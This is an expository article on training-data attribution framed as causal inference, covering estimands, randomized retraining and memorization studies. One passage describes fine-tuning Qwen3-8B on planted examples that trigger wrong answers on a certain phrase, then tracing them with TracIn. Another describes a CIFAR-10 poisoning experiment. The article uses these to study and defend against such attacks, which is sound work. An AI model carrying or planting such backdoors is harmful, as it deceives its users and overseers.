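# Training-Data Attribution as Causal Inference: Treating the Training Set as an Experiment

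## The training set as a treatment

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the examples in its training set. An engineer might ask which web pages led a chatbot to repeat a false claim, or whether a batch of mislabelled photographs made an image classifier worse. These are causal questions because they ask what the model would have been like with different training data. Statisticians have long worked on such questions in medicine and economics, such as what would have happened to a patient without a drug. Their methods carry over to training, where including an example in the training set is the treatment and the finished model's behaviour is the outcome.

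Most studies attribute a model's behavior to individual training examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some instead attribute it to single tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or to whole domains of text.

### From data to a measured outcome

A training example is one item of data, such as a labeled photograph or a passage of text. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a rule that uses them to turn an input into an output. For a photograph, the output might be a score for each possible label, and for a passage of text, it is a probability for each possible next token.

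The learning algorithm sets the parameters. For a neural network, it starts from random values. At each of thousands of steps, it takes a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the model's outputs are on that batch (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the whole process in three stages: choose the data, apply the learning algorithm, and measure the resulting model. Everything about training except the data counts as part of the algorithm, including the size of the parameter shifts.

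Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data usually give two different models, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. The seed stands for all these random choices. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. The dataset determines this distribution, and the seed selects one model from it.

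Now number the available examples from 1 to *n*, and let *S* be the subset that goes into the training set. Write

Y(S, seed)

for the result of training on *S* with that seed and then measuring the target. The target is whatever behaviour the study is about: the loss on one test photograph, the probability of one sentence, the accuracy on a thousand questions. Instead of naming the subset one can write down its assignment, a list of *n* zeros and ones with a one for each example that is in. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, showed how far this bare list goes. They predicted the outcomes of training image classifiers from the zeros and ones alone, without any information about what the images contained.

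The notation does not specify what "leaving out an example" means. *GRASP* (2026) first fixes a training recipe, which consists of the architecture, the distribution of starting values, the optimizer, the number of updates and the policy for ordering the data. If the number of updates stays fixed, the algorithm uses the remaining examples slightly more often. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed instead, the run may end slightly sooner. Ilyas and Engstrom instead keep the example in its place in the batch and give its loss a weight of zero.

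Removing a training example and giving it extra weight are different treatments, and the difference can matter. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a classifier of clothing images simple enough that they could compute effects accurately. The treatments produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, and estimation error did not cause the difference. Medicine has the same problem when "taking the drug" covers several doses. Causal consistency, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes it, requires that any variation in the form of a treatment not meaningfully change its effect.

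### Potential outcomes and what can go wrong with them

Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, introduce the central idea with the example of a vaccine. Each person has two potential outcomes: whether they would catch the disease if vaccinated, and whether they would catch it if not. The vaccine's effect on that person is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person is either vaccinated or not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes it as a missing-data problem, in which a table has one column for each potential outcome and every row has at least one blank entry.

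For training, the potential outcomes are the values of Y(S, seed) for all the different subsets S, and a finished model reveals only one of them. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, ask how much better a language model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. They can run the trained model on the passage to measure its prediction, but they can't do the same for a model trained without the passage, because that model doesn't exist.

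The standard solution is **random assignment**. If a coin toss decides whether each person gets the vaccine, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. The average outcome among the vaccinated is then an unbiased estimate of what the average would be if everyone were vaccinated, and the average among the unvaccinated is an unbiased estimate of what it would be if no one were. The difference between them estimates the average effect of the vaccine, though its effect on any one person remains unknown. In training, the coin toss decides whether an example goes into the training set, and the probability that it does is the inclusion rate.

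Web crawlers don't collect pages at random, however, which can lead to **confounding**. Hardt and Recht give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which appeared to protect against cardiovascular disease until researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder. In training, confounding is a difference between the trained-on and left-out examples, or in what accompanies them, that also affects the outcome. Document date is a common source. To test whether a language model has memorised its training data, researchers often compare older documents, which it trained on, with documents from after its training data ends. The two sets also differ in topic and style, which can also affect the result.

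In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) measured how badly this can mislead. They fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then used its loss to tell those titles from others. When the other titles came from the second Trump administration, the trained-on title got the better score in more than 95% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to about 60% when they used Biden titles held back at random, which shows that most of the apparent memory was a difference in how the two administrations write.

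Comparing like with like may correct for confounding, but it requires **overlap**, meaning that every treatment in the comparison must have had a non-zero chance of occurring for every kind of unit. If doctors never give a drug to patients with severe kidney disease, hospital records contain no treated patients of that kind, and statistical adjustment can't make up for their absence. Even and colleagues correct their comparisons by giving more weight to left-out documents that resemble the trained-on ones. This assumes that each sort of trained-on document could also have appeared among the left-out ones. The assumption may be reasonable for wording and topic, but it is false for publication date whenever a cutoff date separates the two groups, so the correction works only to the extent that the date matters through wording and topic.

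Under the assumption of **no interference**, one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment other units receive. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of infant feeding, where one baby's weight does not usually change because another baby is breastfed. But vaccinating some people against influenza also protects their neighbours. Random assignment does not remove this problem. *Comparing the effectiveness of different vaccines*, a study protocol, acknowledges that even a randomized version of the planned study would violate the assumption. In training, interference means that the outcome measured for one example depends on whether other examples were in the training set. If a passage is left out but a near copy is included, the model will still predict the passage well.

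An effect is **identifiable** if an unlimited amount of the data a study can collect would be enough to determine it. Suppose one hospital gives all its patients a new drug and another gives all its patients the old one. A million more patients would not separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the hospital. Likewise, if two examples are always included in the training set or left out together, no number of training runs can separate their effects.

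Lesci and colleagues set out three steps, in order. The first is to define the estimand, the exact quantity one wants to learn. The second is to state the assumptions under which observable data determine that quantity. The third is to choose an estimator, a procedure for estimating it from a finite sample. Much confusion about attribution comes from choosing an estimator before completing the first two steps.

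### Buying counterfactuals with compute

The main difference from medicine is that a model can be trained again, whereas a patient cannot be both treated and untreated. A researcher can keep the seed, remove the example, rerun the algorithm and measure the target. This fills in the missing entry in the table, using money and electricity rather than statistical assumptions. Ilyas and Engstrom use this approach, fixing the starting values and the order of the data so that the outcome depends only on which examples carry weight. The effect of an example on one particular model can then be computed and checked. If the seed varies between the two runs, part of the difference is due to chance, and one needs several runs on each side to average it out.

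Computing a counterfactual takes very little time for small image classifiers. Ilyas, Park and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection whose training set has 50,000 small photographs. Training one model on a random half of them took 17 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. They trained 300,000 such models, which would take about a week at their stated rate of 40,000 a day on a machine with eight of these processors.

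The number of counterfactuals grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Each example is either in or out, so *n* examples give 2 to the power *n* possible datasets. Ten examples give 1,024 and fifty give more than a thousand trillion. For the 50,000 photographs, the count has 15,052 digits, even with the seed fixed. Some natural ways of dividing credit refer to all of these datasets. One is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that computing it exactly would take on the order of 2 to the power *n* evaluations. Even if retraining takes little compute, researchers can observe the results for only a tiny fraction of the possible datasets and have to infer the rest. This again calls for random sampling and raises the question of what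 a sample can identify.

The constraint is harsher for large language models. Almost no one can afford to retrain them repeatedly, and outsiders usually know neither the full training set nor the algorithm. They can do one training run at most, and often have only a model that someone else trained.

### Two choices of unit

In statistics, a unit is the thing that receives a treatment and yields an outcome, such as the patient in a drug trial. In training, two different things could be the unit, and each choice leads to a quite different experiment.

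One can treat each training run as a unit that gets *n* treatments at once, each a yes-or-no decision about including one example, much as a patient in a trial of several drugs might take any combination of them. Lin and colleagues drew on the literature about experiments of this kind. The outcome is one number per target. Adding an example to one run doesn't affect another run's model, so there is no interference between units. Examples can still work together within a run, but that is an interaction between treatments, which one can measure with enough runs. The same runs also serve many targets, because measuring a trained model takes little compute compared with training it. The drawback is that the sample size is only the number of runs.

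The alternative is to treat each example as a unit. Its treatment is being included in the training set or left out, and its outcome is typically how well the model predicts that example. One run can supply thousands of units, which is why this view suits large models. The treatment can also include timing. Lesci and colleagues record the training step at which the algorithm used each passage, with "never" as one of the options. But because all the examples share one model, every inclusion decision can affect every outcome, so interference is inherent in this approach.

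Suppose two web pages carry the same press release, and we measure the probability that a model correctly completes the release's first sentence. The probability is 0.1 if the training set contains neither page and 0.8 if it contains one or both. Adding the first page therefore raises the probability by 0.7 if the second is absent and has no effect if it is present. If the unit is the training run, this dependence is an interaction between two treatments, which we can measure by training on all four combinations of pages. If the unit is the training example, the same dependence is interference, because the first page's outcome depends on whether the second page is in the training set. A single run shows only one of the four combinations.

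Separate training runs can also remove this kind of interference. In what Even and colleagues call the multi-run setting, every example gets its own run and its own coin toss, which makes the experiment an ordinary randomized trial. If all the tosses are made within one run, it is a randomized trial with interference. If there is no training run, only a finished model and two sets of documents, it is an observational study with both interference and confounding.

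The choice of unit also limits which effects a researcher can estimate. A researcher who includes or excludes each of 10,000 passages by coin toss and trains once can estimate the average effect of inclusion across those passages, provided that no single passage affects the model too much. They cannot estimate the effect of one particular passage, because it had only one toss and one outcome, like a patient in a clinical trial. They also cannot determine which passages produced some other behaviour of the model, because a single run gives only one measurement of that behaviour. Estimating the effects of particular examples requires either many training runs or a way to approximate their results.

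### Whole stages as treatments

The treatment can be an entire stage of training rather than an example. Developers usually build a language model in stages: a long first stage on general text, then one on narrower data, then one that trains it to behave as an assistant. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a stage as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the behaviour of the actual model and Y(0) is the behaviour the model would have had if training had skipped every update in that stage and used the same batches in the others. The paper estimates Y(0) without retraining, by approximating how the changes made at each step carry forward through later steps.

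Three training stages can be included or skipped in only eight combinations, so the number of possible datasets is no longer unmanageable. But skipping a stage removes its learning rate and other optimizer settings along with its data, so a large effect suggests that the stage matters without showing that its examples are the cause.

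## Which effect is being asked about

An example's effect on a model depends on the other examples in the training set. To summarize that effect in a single number, a researcher must choose whether to keep all the other examples, keep a random half of them, or average over many possible training sets. Each choice defines a different estimand, and the values can differ widely even when they are computed exactly.

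Three training examples are enough to show this. Two of them, *a* and *b*, are duplicates, such as two copies of one press release, and *c* is an unrelated page. U(S) is the outcome of training on the set S, averaged over seeds. It is 1 if S contains *a*, *b* or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Including *c* adds 0.2 in either case.

### Removing one example from the full set

Let D be the full training set of *n* examples. The leave-one-out effect of example *i* is

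LOO(i) = U(D) − U(D without i)

Removing *a* alone leaves the outcome at 1.2 because *b* is still there, so the effect of *a* is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The effect of *b* is 0 for the same reason, and the effect of *c* is 0.2. Removing *a* and *b* together lowers the outcome from 1.2 to 0.2, so their joint effect is 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

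The same pattern appears in real training. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on a few clusters of points. Removing any one point from a cluster of several did not move the network's decision boundary, so the only point with a non-zero leave-one-out effect was the one that was alone in its cluster.

### Averaging over smaller training sets

One can instead ask what *i* adds to a smaller set of other examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, fix a size *m* and define

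Effect at size m = average of U(S + i) − U(S) over all sets S of m − 1 other examples

With *m* = 1, the set S is empty and *a* has an effect of 1. With *m* = 2, S contains either *b* or *c*, and the average effect is 0.5. With *m* = 3, the effect is the leave-one-out effect, which is 0. Feldman and Zhang chose *m* = 0.7*n* as a compromise, since a larger *m* comes closer to leave-one-out but gives fewer models that lack a given example.

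Feldman and Zhang measure this quantity by training every model on *m* examples, then comparing the models that had *i* with those that did not. The models without *i* therefore have one more of the other examples, which can distort the result. In our case with *m* = 2, the two training sets containing *a* average 1.1 and the only one without it gives 1.2. The comparison yields −0.1 instead of the defined value of 0.5, because leaving *a* out forced both *b* and *c* in. The discrepancy shrinks as the training sets grow, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, and with tens of thousands of examples one can ignore it.

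Separate coin tosses avoid the trap, because including one example then has no bearing on the others. If each other example enters S with probability *p*, the inclusion rate, the effect is

AME(i, p) = expected value of U(S + i) − U(S)

This is the average treatment effect of the example, and Lin and colleagues call it the average marginal effect, or AME. Adding *a* raises the outcome by 1 when *b* is absent and by nothing when *b* is present, so its AME is 1 − *p*. At *p* = 1 this is the leave-one-out effect. The AME of *c* is 0.2 at every rate. Lin and colleagues also let the rate vary: before each training run they draw *p* from some distribution, such as an even choice among a few values, and the AME is then the average over that distribution. (A regression can estimate it for all examples at once.)

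### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

Under the Shapley rule from game theory, the players arrive in random order, and each gets the average of what they add on arrival. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data, with the examples as players and the model's performance as the payoff. In symbols,

Shapley(i) = sum over all S without i of [U(S + i) − U(S)] / (n × C(n − 1, |S|))

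where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S.

The Shapley value is the AME with *p* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose every example, including *i*, gets an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be *i*'s number, and let S contain the examples with lower numbers. Each of the other examples then enters S with probability *p*, as the AME requires. S is also the set of examples that come before *i* when all *n* are sorted by number, and that order is random. So the AME is the average effect of adding *i* when the examples arrive in random order, which is *i*'s Shapley value. Lin and colleagues reach the same result by counting. A uniform *p* makes every size of S from 0 to *n* − 1 equally likely, and all subsets of a given size are equally likely, which gives the weights in the formula. For *a*, the Shapley value is the average of 1 − *p* over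 all rates, which is 0.5.

The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, is the AME at a rate of one half. Every subset of the other examples then has the same probability, so

Banzhaf(i) = sum over all S without i of [U(S + i) − U(S)] / 2^(n − 1)

The Shapley value weights all subset *sizes* equally, while the Banzhaf value weights all *subsets* equally. The two weightings differ greatly in a large dataset, because almost all subsets contain close to half of the examples. Of all the subsets of 50,000 photographs, more than 99% contain between 24,700 and 25,300. Feldman and Zhang remark that their quantity at *m* = *n*/2 is close to the Shapley value, on the grounds that a uniformly random subset has about that size, but that reasoning leads to the Banzhaf value instead.

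The Shapley and Banzhaf values of *a* are both 0.5 only because there are two copies. With *k* copies, adding one matters only if the other *k* − 1 are all absent, so its AME is (1 − *p*) to the power *k* − 1. The Banzhaf value halves with each additional copy, while the Shapley value is 1/*k*. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves the Shapley result for groups of interchangeable points in general.

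| Estimand | One of 2 copies | One of 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| AME at rate 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| Banzhaf (AME at rate 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Shapley (AME at uniform rate) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AME at rate 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Removing all copies together | 1 | 1 |

### Different questions, different answers

The rows of this table are answers to different questions, all calculated from the same outcomes, so no experiment could show that one row is right and another wrong. If a publisher asks whether withdrawing page *a* would change the model, the answer is no, because the leave-one-out effect is 0. If the publisher owns both copies and would withdraw them together, the effect is 1. Someone who wants to divide a payment of 1.2 among the three pages could use the Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The unrelated page *c* gets 0.2 under every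 definition, so the choice of definition matters only where examples interact.

Shapley values always add up to the gain from the whole training set, a property called efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou instead argued for the Shapley value from three conditions for a fair valuation: an example that never changes the outcome gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and values add up across separate performance measures. They wrongly claimed that leave-one-out fails these conditions and that only the Shapley value, up to a constant multiple, meets them. Leave-one-out meets all three, and in our example it treats *a* and *b* alike by giving both zero. Wang and Jia (2022) explain in *Data Banzhaf* that the three conditions admit a family of values, called semivalues, which includes leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, and that efficiency is needed to single out Shapley. Efficiency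 matters for splitting money but much less for finding bad data, where people only use the ranking. Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value there because its ranking withstands the most noise in the measured outcomes.

An engineer cannot determine which examples to keep from any of these numbers. Suppose there is room for two of the three. The two highest Shapley values belong to *a* and *b*, which together give an outcome of 1, whereas *a* and *c* would give 1.2. Deleting every example with a leave-one-out effect of zero is worse, because it removes both copies and leaves an outcome of 0.2. Bai and Zhi calculate how much fixed scores can miss in a large pool made up of ten equal groups of interchangeable points. All the scores are tied, so picking the ten highest-scoring points covers only about 6.5 of the groups on average, whereas choosing each point in light of those already chosen covers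 all ten.

### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Estimands can disagree because of the other examples in the training set. Li and colleagues examine three more sources of disagreement: the behaviour measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention. They call these three choices together a specification. Under a given specification, the effect is the expected difference in the measured behaviour between the new model and the actual one.

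Attribution methods can rank examples differently for two reasons. One is *specification mismatch*, where the methods target different quantities and would disagree even if both were accurate. The other is *approximation error*, the gap between a method's result and the quantity it targets. Two methods that target the same quantity can disagree only if at least one of them is inaccurate.

To isolate the effect of mismatch, Li and colleagues used their regularized logistic regression, trained on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. This model's loss has a single minimum, so retraining has one correct result, which doesn't depend on the seed. For each of 1,000 query images, they ranked 1,000 training images by their effect, changed one part of the specification, and ranked them again. They repeated this with three random draws of the data.

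They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They compared the loss on the query image with three other behaviours: the logit (the raw score for the image's label), the hard margin (that score's lead over the next highest) and the soft margin (a smooth version of that lead).

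| Part changed | Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and very slight extra weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and much larger extra weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One training step and five | 0.957 |
| Training process | One training step and full re-optimization | 0.043 |

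A tau of 0.408 means that the two rankings order about 70% of pairs the same way. The loss and the logit can give different rankings because a training image can raise the score for the right label while raising the score for a wrong one even more. When the intervention changes, the rankings disagree more at the top, where people usually look. The two lists of the top 5% of images shared 94% of their images when the extra weight was tiny and 59% when it was large.

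The near-zero agreement between rankings in the last row is the most striking result. One ranking is based on the model's response to a single training step on an image. The other is based on its response after it settles at a new optimum, where all the other training images can counteract the change. Li and colleagues computed this second response from the curvature of the loss, for a very small change in the image's weight. Either response can legitimately be called "the effect of this image".

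The loss and the soft margin agree perfectly because each is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of the other, so with the signs aligned they rank any set of models in the same order. This holds for one retrained model per example but can fail for averages. Suppose adding one example to two random subsets gives outcomes of 2 and 2, and adding another gives 0 and 3. The first example has the higher average. If we square the outcomes before averaging, the averages are 4 and 4.5, so the second ranks higher. Anyone estimating an AME therefore has to choose the outcome scale carefully, even among scales that rank individual models identically.

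Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, and most of the pattern held. The loss again agreed perfectly with the soft margin and only moderately with the logit, at 0.501. But agreement between removal and extra weight fell to about zero. I am wary of attributing this drop to the intervention alone, since training a neural network can lead to many different solutions, and small differences in optimization could also scramble the ranking.

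The choice of behaviour also matters for large models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They tried to find those 500 with TracIn, a method that adds up how well an example's training updates align with the chosen behaviour. On a score where random guessing gets about 0.1 and perfect detection gets 1, TracIn reached 0.48 when the behaviour was the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when it was the logit of the answer. The loss on the whole response mostly reflects the wording of the explanation, which the planted examples did not change. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest using the logit cut the planted behaviour from 81% of trigger questions to about 5%.

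A method can also look inaccurate because people compare it with the wrong estimand. Influence functions are often used to estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reports that Bae and colleagues found that, in practice, these estimates can instead track the proximal response, which is roughly how the model would change if it had to stay close to its current state.

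### How large should the other training set be?

Li and colleagues specify the effect with the rest of the training set held fixed. To cover the AME, their specification needs a fourth entry for the distribution of the other examples, and researchers disagree about which distribution to use.

The argument for measuring effects on smaller training sets is that effects near the full dataset are often too close to zero to be informative. In a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues planted training photographs that made the model mislabel a test photograph. They then trained models on random subsets of many sizes and recorded the score for the wrong label. Randomly discarding up to half of the training data did not change the score, so each planted photograph had a leave-one-out effect of about zero, even though the planted photographs caused the error. The score rose from zero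 to one only as the subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data. Lin and colleagues used many inclusion rates because they could not have known this range beforehand.

For the ten copies in the table, one copy has an effect of one in a billion at a rate of 0.9, which is too small for any practical number of training runs to detect. At a rate of 0.1 the effect is 0.39, and a few dozen runs might be enough. Noise is another reason to favor small subsets. Hammoudeh and Lowd report Kwon and Zou's finding that the randomness of training distorts estimates from large subsets more than those from small ones. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley therefore gives small subsets more weight.

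In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object that the Shapley value measures an example's average contribution to models trained on subsets of the data. People usually want to know its contribution to the one model they actually use, which can be quite different. Wang and colleagues accept that the average suits someone who wants to understand what the data contribute to learning in general.

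Very small subsets are also a problem for the Shapley value, which gives training sets of ten examples as much total weight as training sets of 40,000. The algorithm may not run properly on ten examples, and someone has to decide what the outcome of training on them is. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) argues that an analyst must choose a size below which a set counts as too small and how to treat smaller sets, and that several choices are usually defensible. Different choices can give different values for the same data.

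Wang and colleagues propose a different estimand, In-Run Data Shapley, which is defined on the actual training run. At each step, they consider how much the loss on the target would have changed if the algorithm had updated the run's current parameters using only some of the examples in the batch. They divide the credit for the step among the examples with the Shapley formula, then add up each example's shares over all the steps. This attributes the behaviour of one specific model, but it doesn't measure what the model would have been like without a given example, because every step starts from parameters that the example may already have helped to shape. Suppose the run used *a* early and the model learned the press release from it. A later step on *b* would then change little, and *a* would get most of the credit. Removing *a* would still have had no effect, since the model would have learned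 the same thing from *b*.

For questions about a deployed model, smaller subsets are most useful for finding candidates. An AME of 0.5 for both *a* and *b* shows that either page can produce the behaviour, which leave-one-out misses. Removing both pages from the full training set then gives their joint effect on the deployed model, which is 1.

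## Retraining on random subsets as a randomized experiment

The simplest controlled experiment on a training set is to train many models on random subsets and compare the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Feldman and Zhang did this in 2020 on three standard image collections, and researchers have since repeated it on language models with more than a billion parameters.

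### The difference in means

Draw *t* random subsets of the *n* examples, each containing *m* of them. Train one model on each subset, with a fresh seed, and measure the target on every model. Then, for each example *i*, compute

Estimate(i) = mean outcome of runs with i − mean outcome of runs without i

The press-release pages from the previous section make a small test case. Pages *a* and *b* are copies, and the outcome gains 1 if at least one of them is in the training set. Page *c* adds 0.2. We toss a fair coin for each page to decide whether to include it, rather than fixing the size of the subset. This gives eight equally likely training sets, and we train once on each.

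| Page | Mean of the four runs with it | Mean of the four runs without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

The differences are the pages' average treatment effects at an inclusion rate of one half. All three come from the same eight runs, grouped each time by whether they include a different page. This is a factorial experiment, in which every run combines several treatments and counts toward the estimate for each of them. With 50,000 examples, nobody can train on every combination, but a random sample of combinations estimates the same averages, with some noise.

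Random assignment justifies the subtraction. Because every subset of size *m* was equally likely, the other *m* − 1 examples in the runs that include *i* are a uniformly random set, as S is in the definition of the effect. The mean outcome of these runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of U(S + i). In their proof, Feldman and Zhang estimate the average of U(S) from a second batch of runs on subsets of size *m* − 1, keeping only the runs without *i*. Each of these subsets is also a uniformly random set of *m* − 1 other examples. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so subtracting the second mean from the first gives an unbiased estimate of the effect.

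In their experiments they skipped the second batch and trained only on subsets of size *m*. The resulting distortion is negligible in datasets this large, and each run can serve as a treated run for the examples it includes and a control for those it leaves out.

### How many runs it takes

The effect of one photograph is easily lost in the variation between runs. Lemma 2.1 of Feldman and Zhang limits the error when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether the model labels an image correctly. Let *p* be the inclusion rate or one minus that rate, whichever is smaller. Then

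expected squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The first two terms reflect the numbers of runs on the two sides of the comparison. The third covers the unlikely case in which chance leaves one side with far too few runs. With 2,000 runs and 70% inclusion, *p* is 0.3, and the terms are 1/600, 1/1,400 and a negligible third term, which add up to 0.0024. The standard error of each estimate is at most the square root of this sum, or about 0.05.

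The bound is loose. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. About 1,400 runs include a given image and 600 do not, so the standard error of the plain difference in means is at most the square root of 0.25/1,400 + 0.25/600, or about 0.024. The standard error is even smaller for an image that nearly all the models get right or nearly all get wrong.

The bound does not depend on the number of examples, so two thousand runs give the same precision for each of a thousand examples as for each of a million. Estimating leave-one-out effects takes far more runs, because a run that lacks only example *i* is a control only for *i*. Measuring all *n* effects directly takes on the order of *n* runs divided by the square of the desired standard error, or five million runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. In a small experiment of this kind, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to estimate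 the effects of 50 chosen passages. For each of 50 seeds, it trained the language model GPT2-small once on all 1,024 passages and once without each of the 50 passages in turn.

Random subsets reduce the number of runs needed only if each run leaves out a good share of the data. At 99% inclusion, only about 20 of 2,000 runs would lack a given example, and the standard error could reach 0.11. Estimating an example's effect when nearly all the data is included therefore takes more runs.

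### What Feldman and Zhang found

The experiment tested a theory of why neural networks can fit almost all of their training images, including mislabelled ones, without harm. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposed that the classes in real data contain many rare subgroups, some with only one member in the training set. A model may have to memorize that member's label to do well on similar images later. It can't distinguish a rare but correct example from a mislabelled one, so it memorizes both. If this is right, many training images should each greatly improve accuracy on one or two test images.

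Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They trained each model on a random 70% of the training images. Each ImageNet training run made 100 passes through its data, and each pass took about half an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, so training all 2,000 models on one such machine would have taken more than eleven years.

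They defined a training image's *memorization* as its effect on the chance that the model labels that same image correctly, and its *influence* as its effect on that chance for a test image. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization estimate of at least 0.3. Removing all of these and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The gap is modest, but one might have expected removing the memorized images to improve accuracy, since they included the mislabelled and ambiguous ones.

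To link individual training images to test images, they selected pairs with the same label in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in them | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9% of the test set) | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
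| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts, though other training images may have helped by less than 0.15. The training image and the test image it affected usually looked alike. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4.

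I think the most convincing evidence is a follow-up on CIFAR-100, in which Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that appeared in a pair and retrained on the rest. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall. The removed images had therefore helped almost only with the test images that the experiment had linked them to.

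"Memorization" is a strong word for what the estimate measures. Since the models fit nearly all the images they train on, the first mean is usually close to 1, and the estimate is close to one minus the accuracy on the image when it is left out. A high value mostly indicates that the rest of the data don't predict the image's label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this objection after recomputing the scores on CIFAR-100. It found no correlation between the scores and another measure of memorization, how well a network could also learn a random label for each image. The objection is to the name, and the estimate still validly measures the effect of including the image.

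### A cheaper version that failed

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, and Feldman and Zhang tried to avoid it. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and kept everything except its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label. They then trained only a new last layer for each random subset, which was 720 times faster.

When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, they found 38 training images with a memorization score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. They still found 457 high-influence pairs, but the images in most of them did not look alike. They concluded that most memorization happens in the earlier layers.

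The control group had already received the treatment. The shared layers were trained on every image, so a "left-out" image had still influenced the features that the new last layer used. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Networks trained fully on 70% of the images averaged 72.3% on the test set, but retraining only the last layer gave 75.8%, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%. Random assignment has to control whether an example is used at every stage of training through which it could affect the model.

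### Small effects and exaggerated ones

An influence of 0.01 can't be distinguished from zero when the standard error is 0.02, and halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Many effects of one training example on one test image are probably this small. Together they may be important, but a difference in means can't detect them individually. Part of the noise comes from variation in which other examples each run includes, and regression can remove some of that noise.

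Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the largest of many tends to be too high, because an estimate is more likely to rank first if chance raised it. Suppose 1,000 examples all have a true effect of 0.1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.024. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.18. If we repeated the experiment, the new estimate for that example would probably be around 0.1.

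Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that it is worst when many candidates are close to the top. This is the usual situation in attribution. CIFAR-100, for example, has five million pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label. Among a million pairs with no effect, a standard error of 0.024 would push about 20 estimates above 0.1, but practically none above 0.15.

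Feldman and Zhang chose their threshold of 0.15 with this in mind. They did the whole CIFAR-100 procedure twice, with 2,000 runs each time, and selected 1,095 pairs the first time and 1,062 the second. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Agreement was clearly lower at thresholds around 0.1. The memorization estimates were hardly affected, because there are far fewer of them and many are large.

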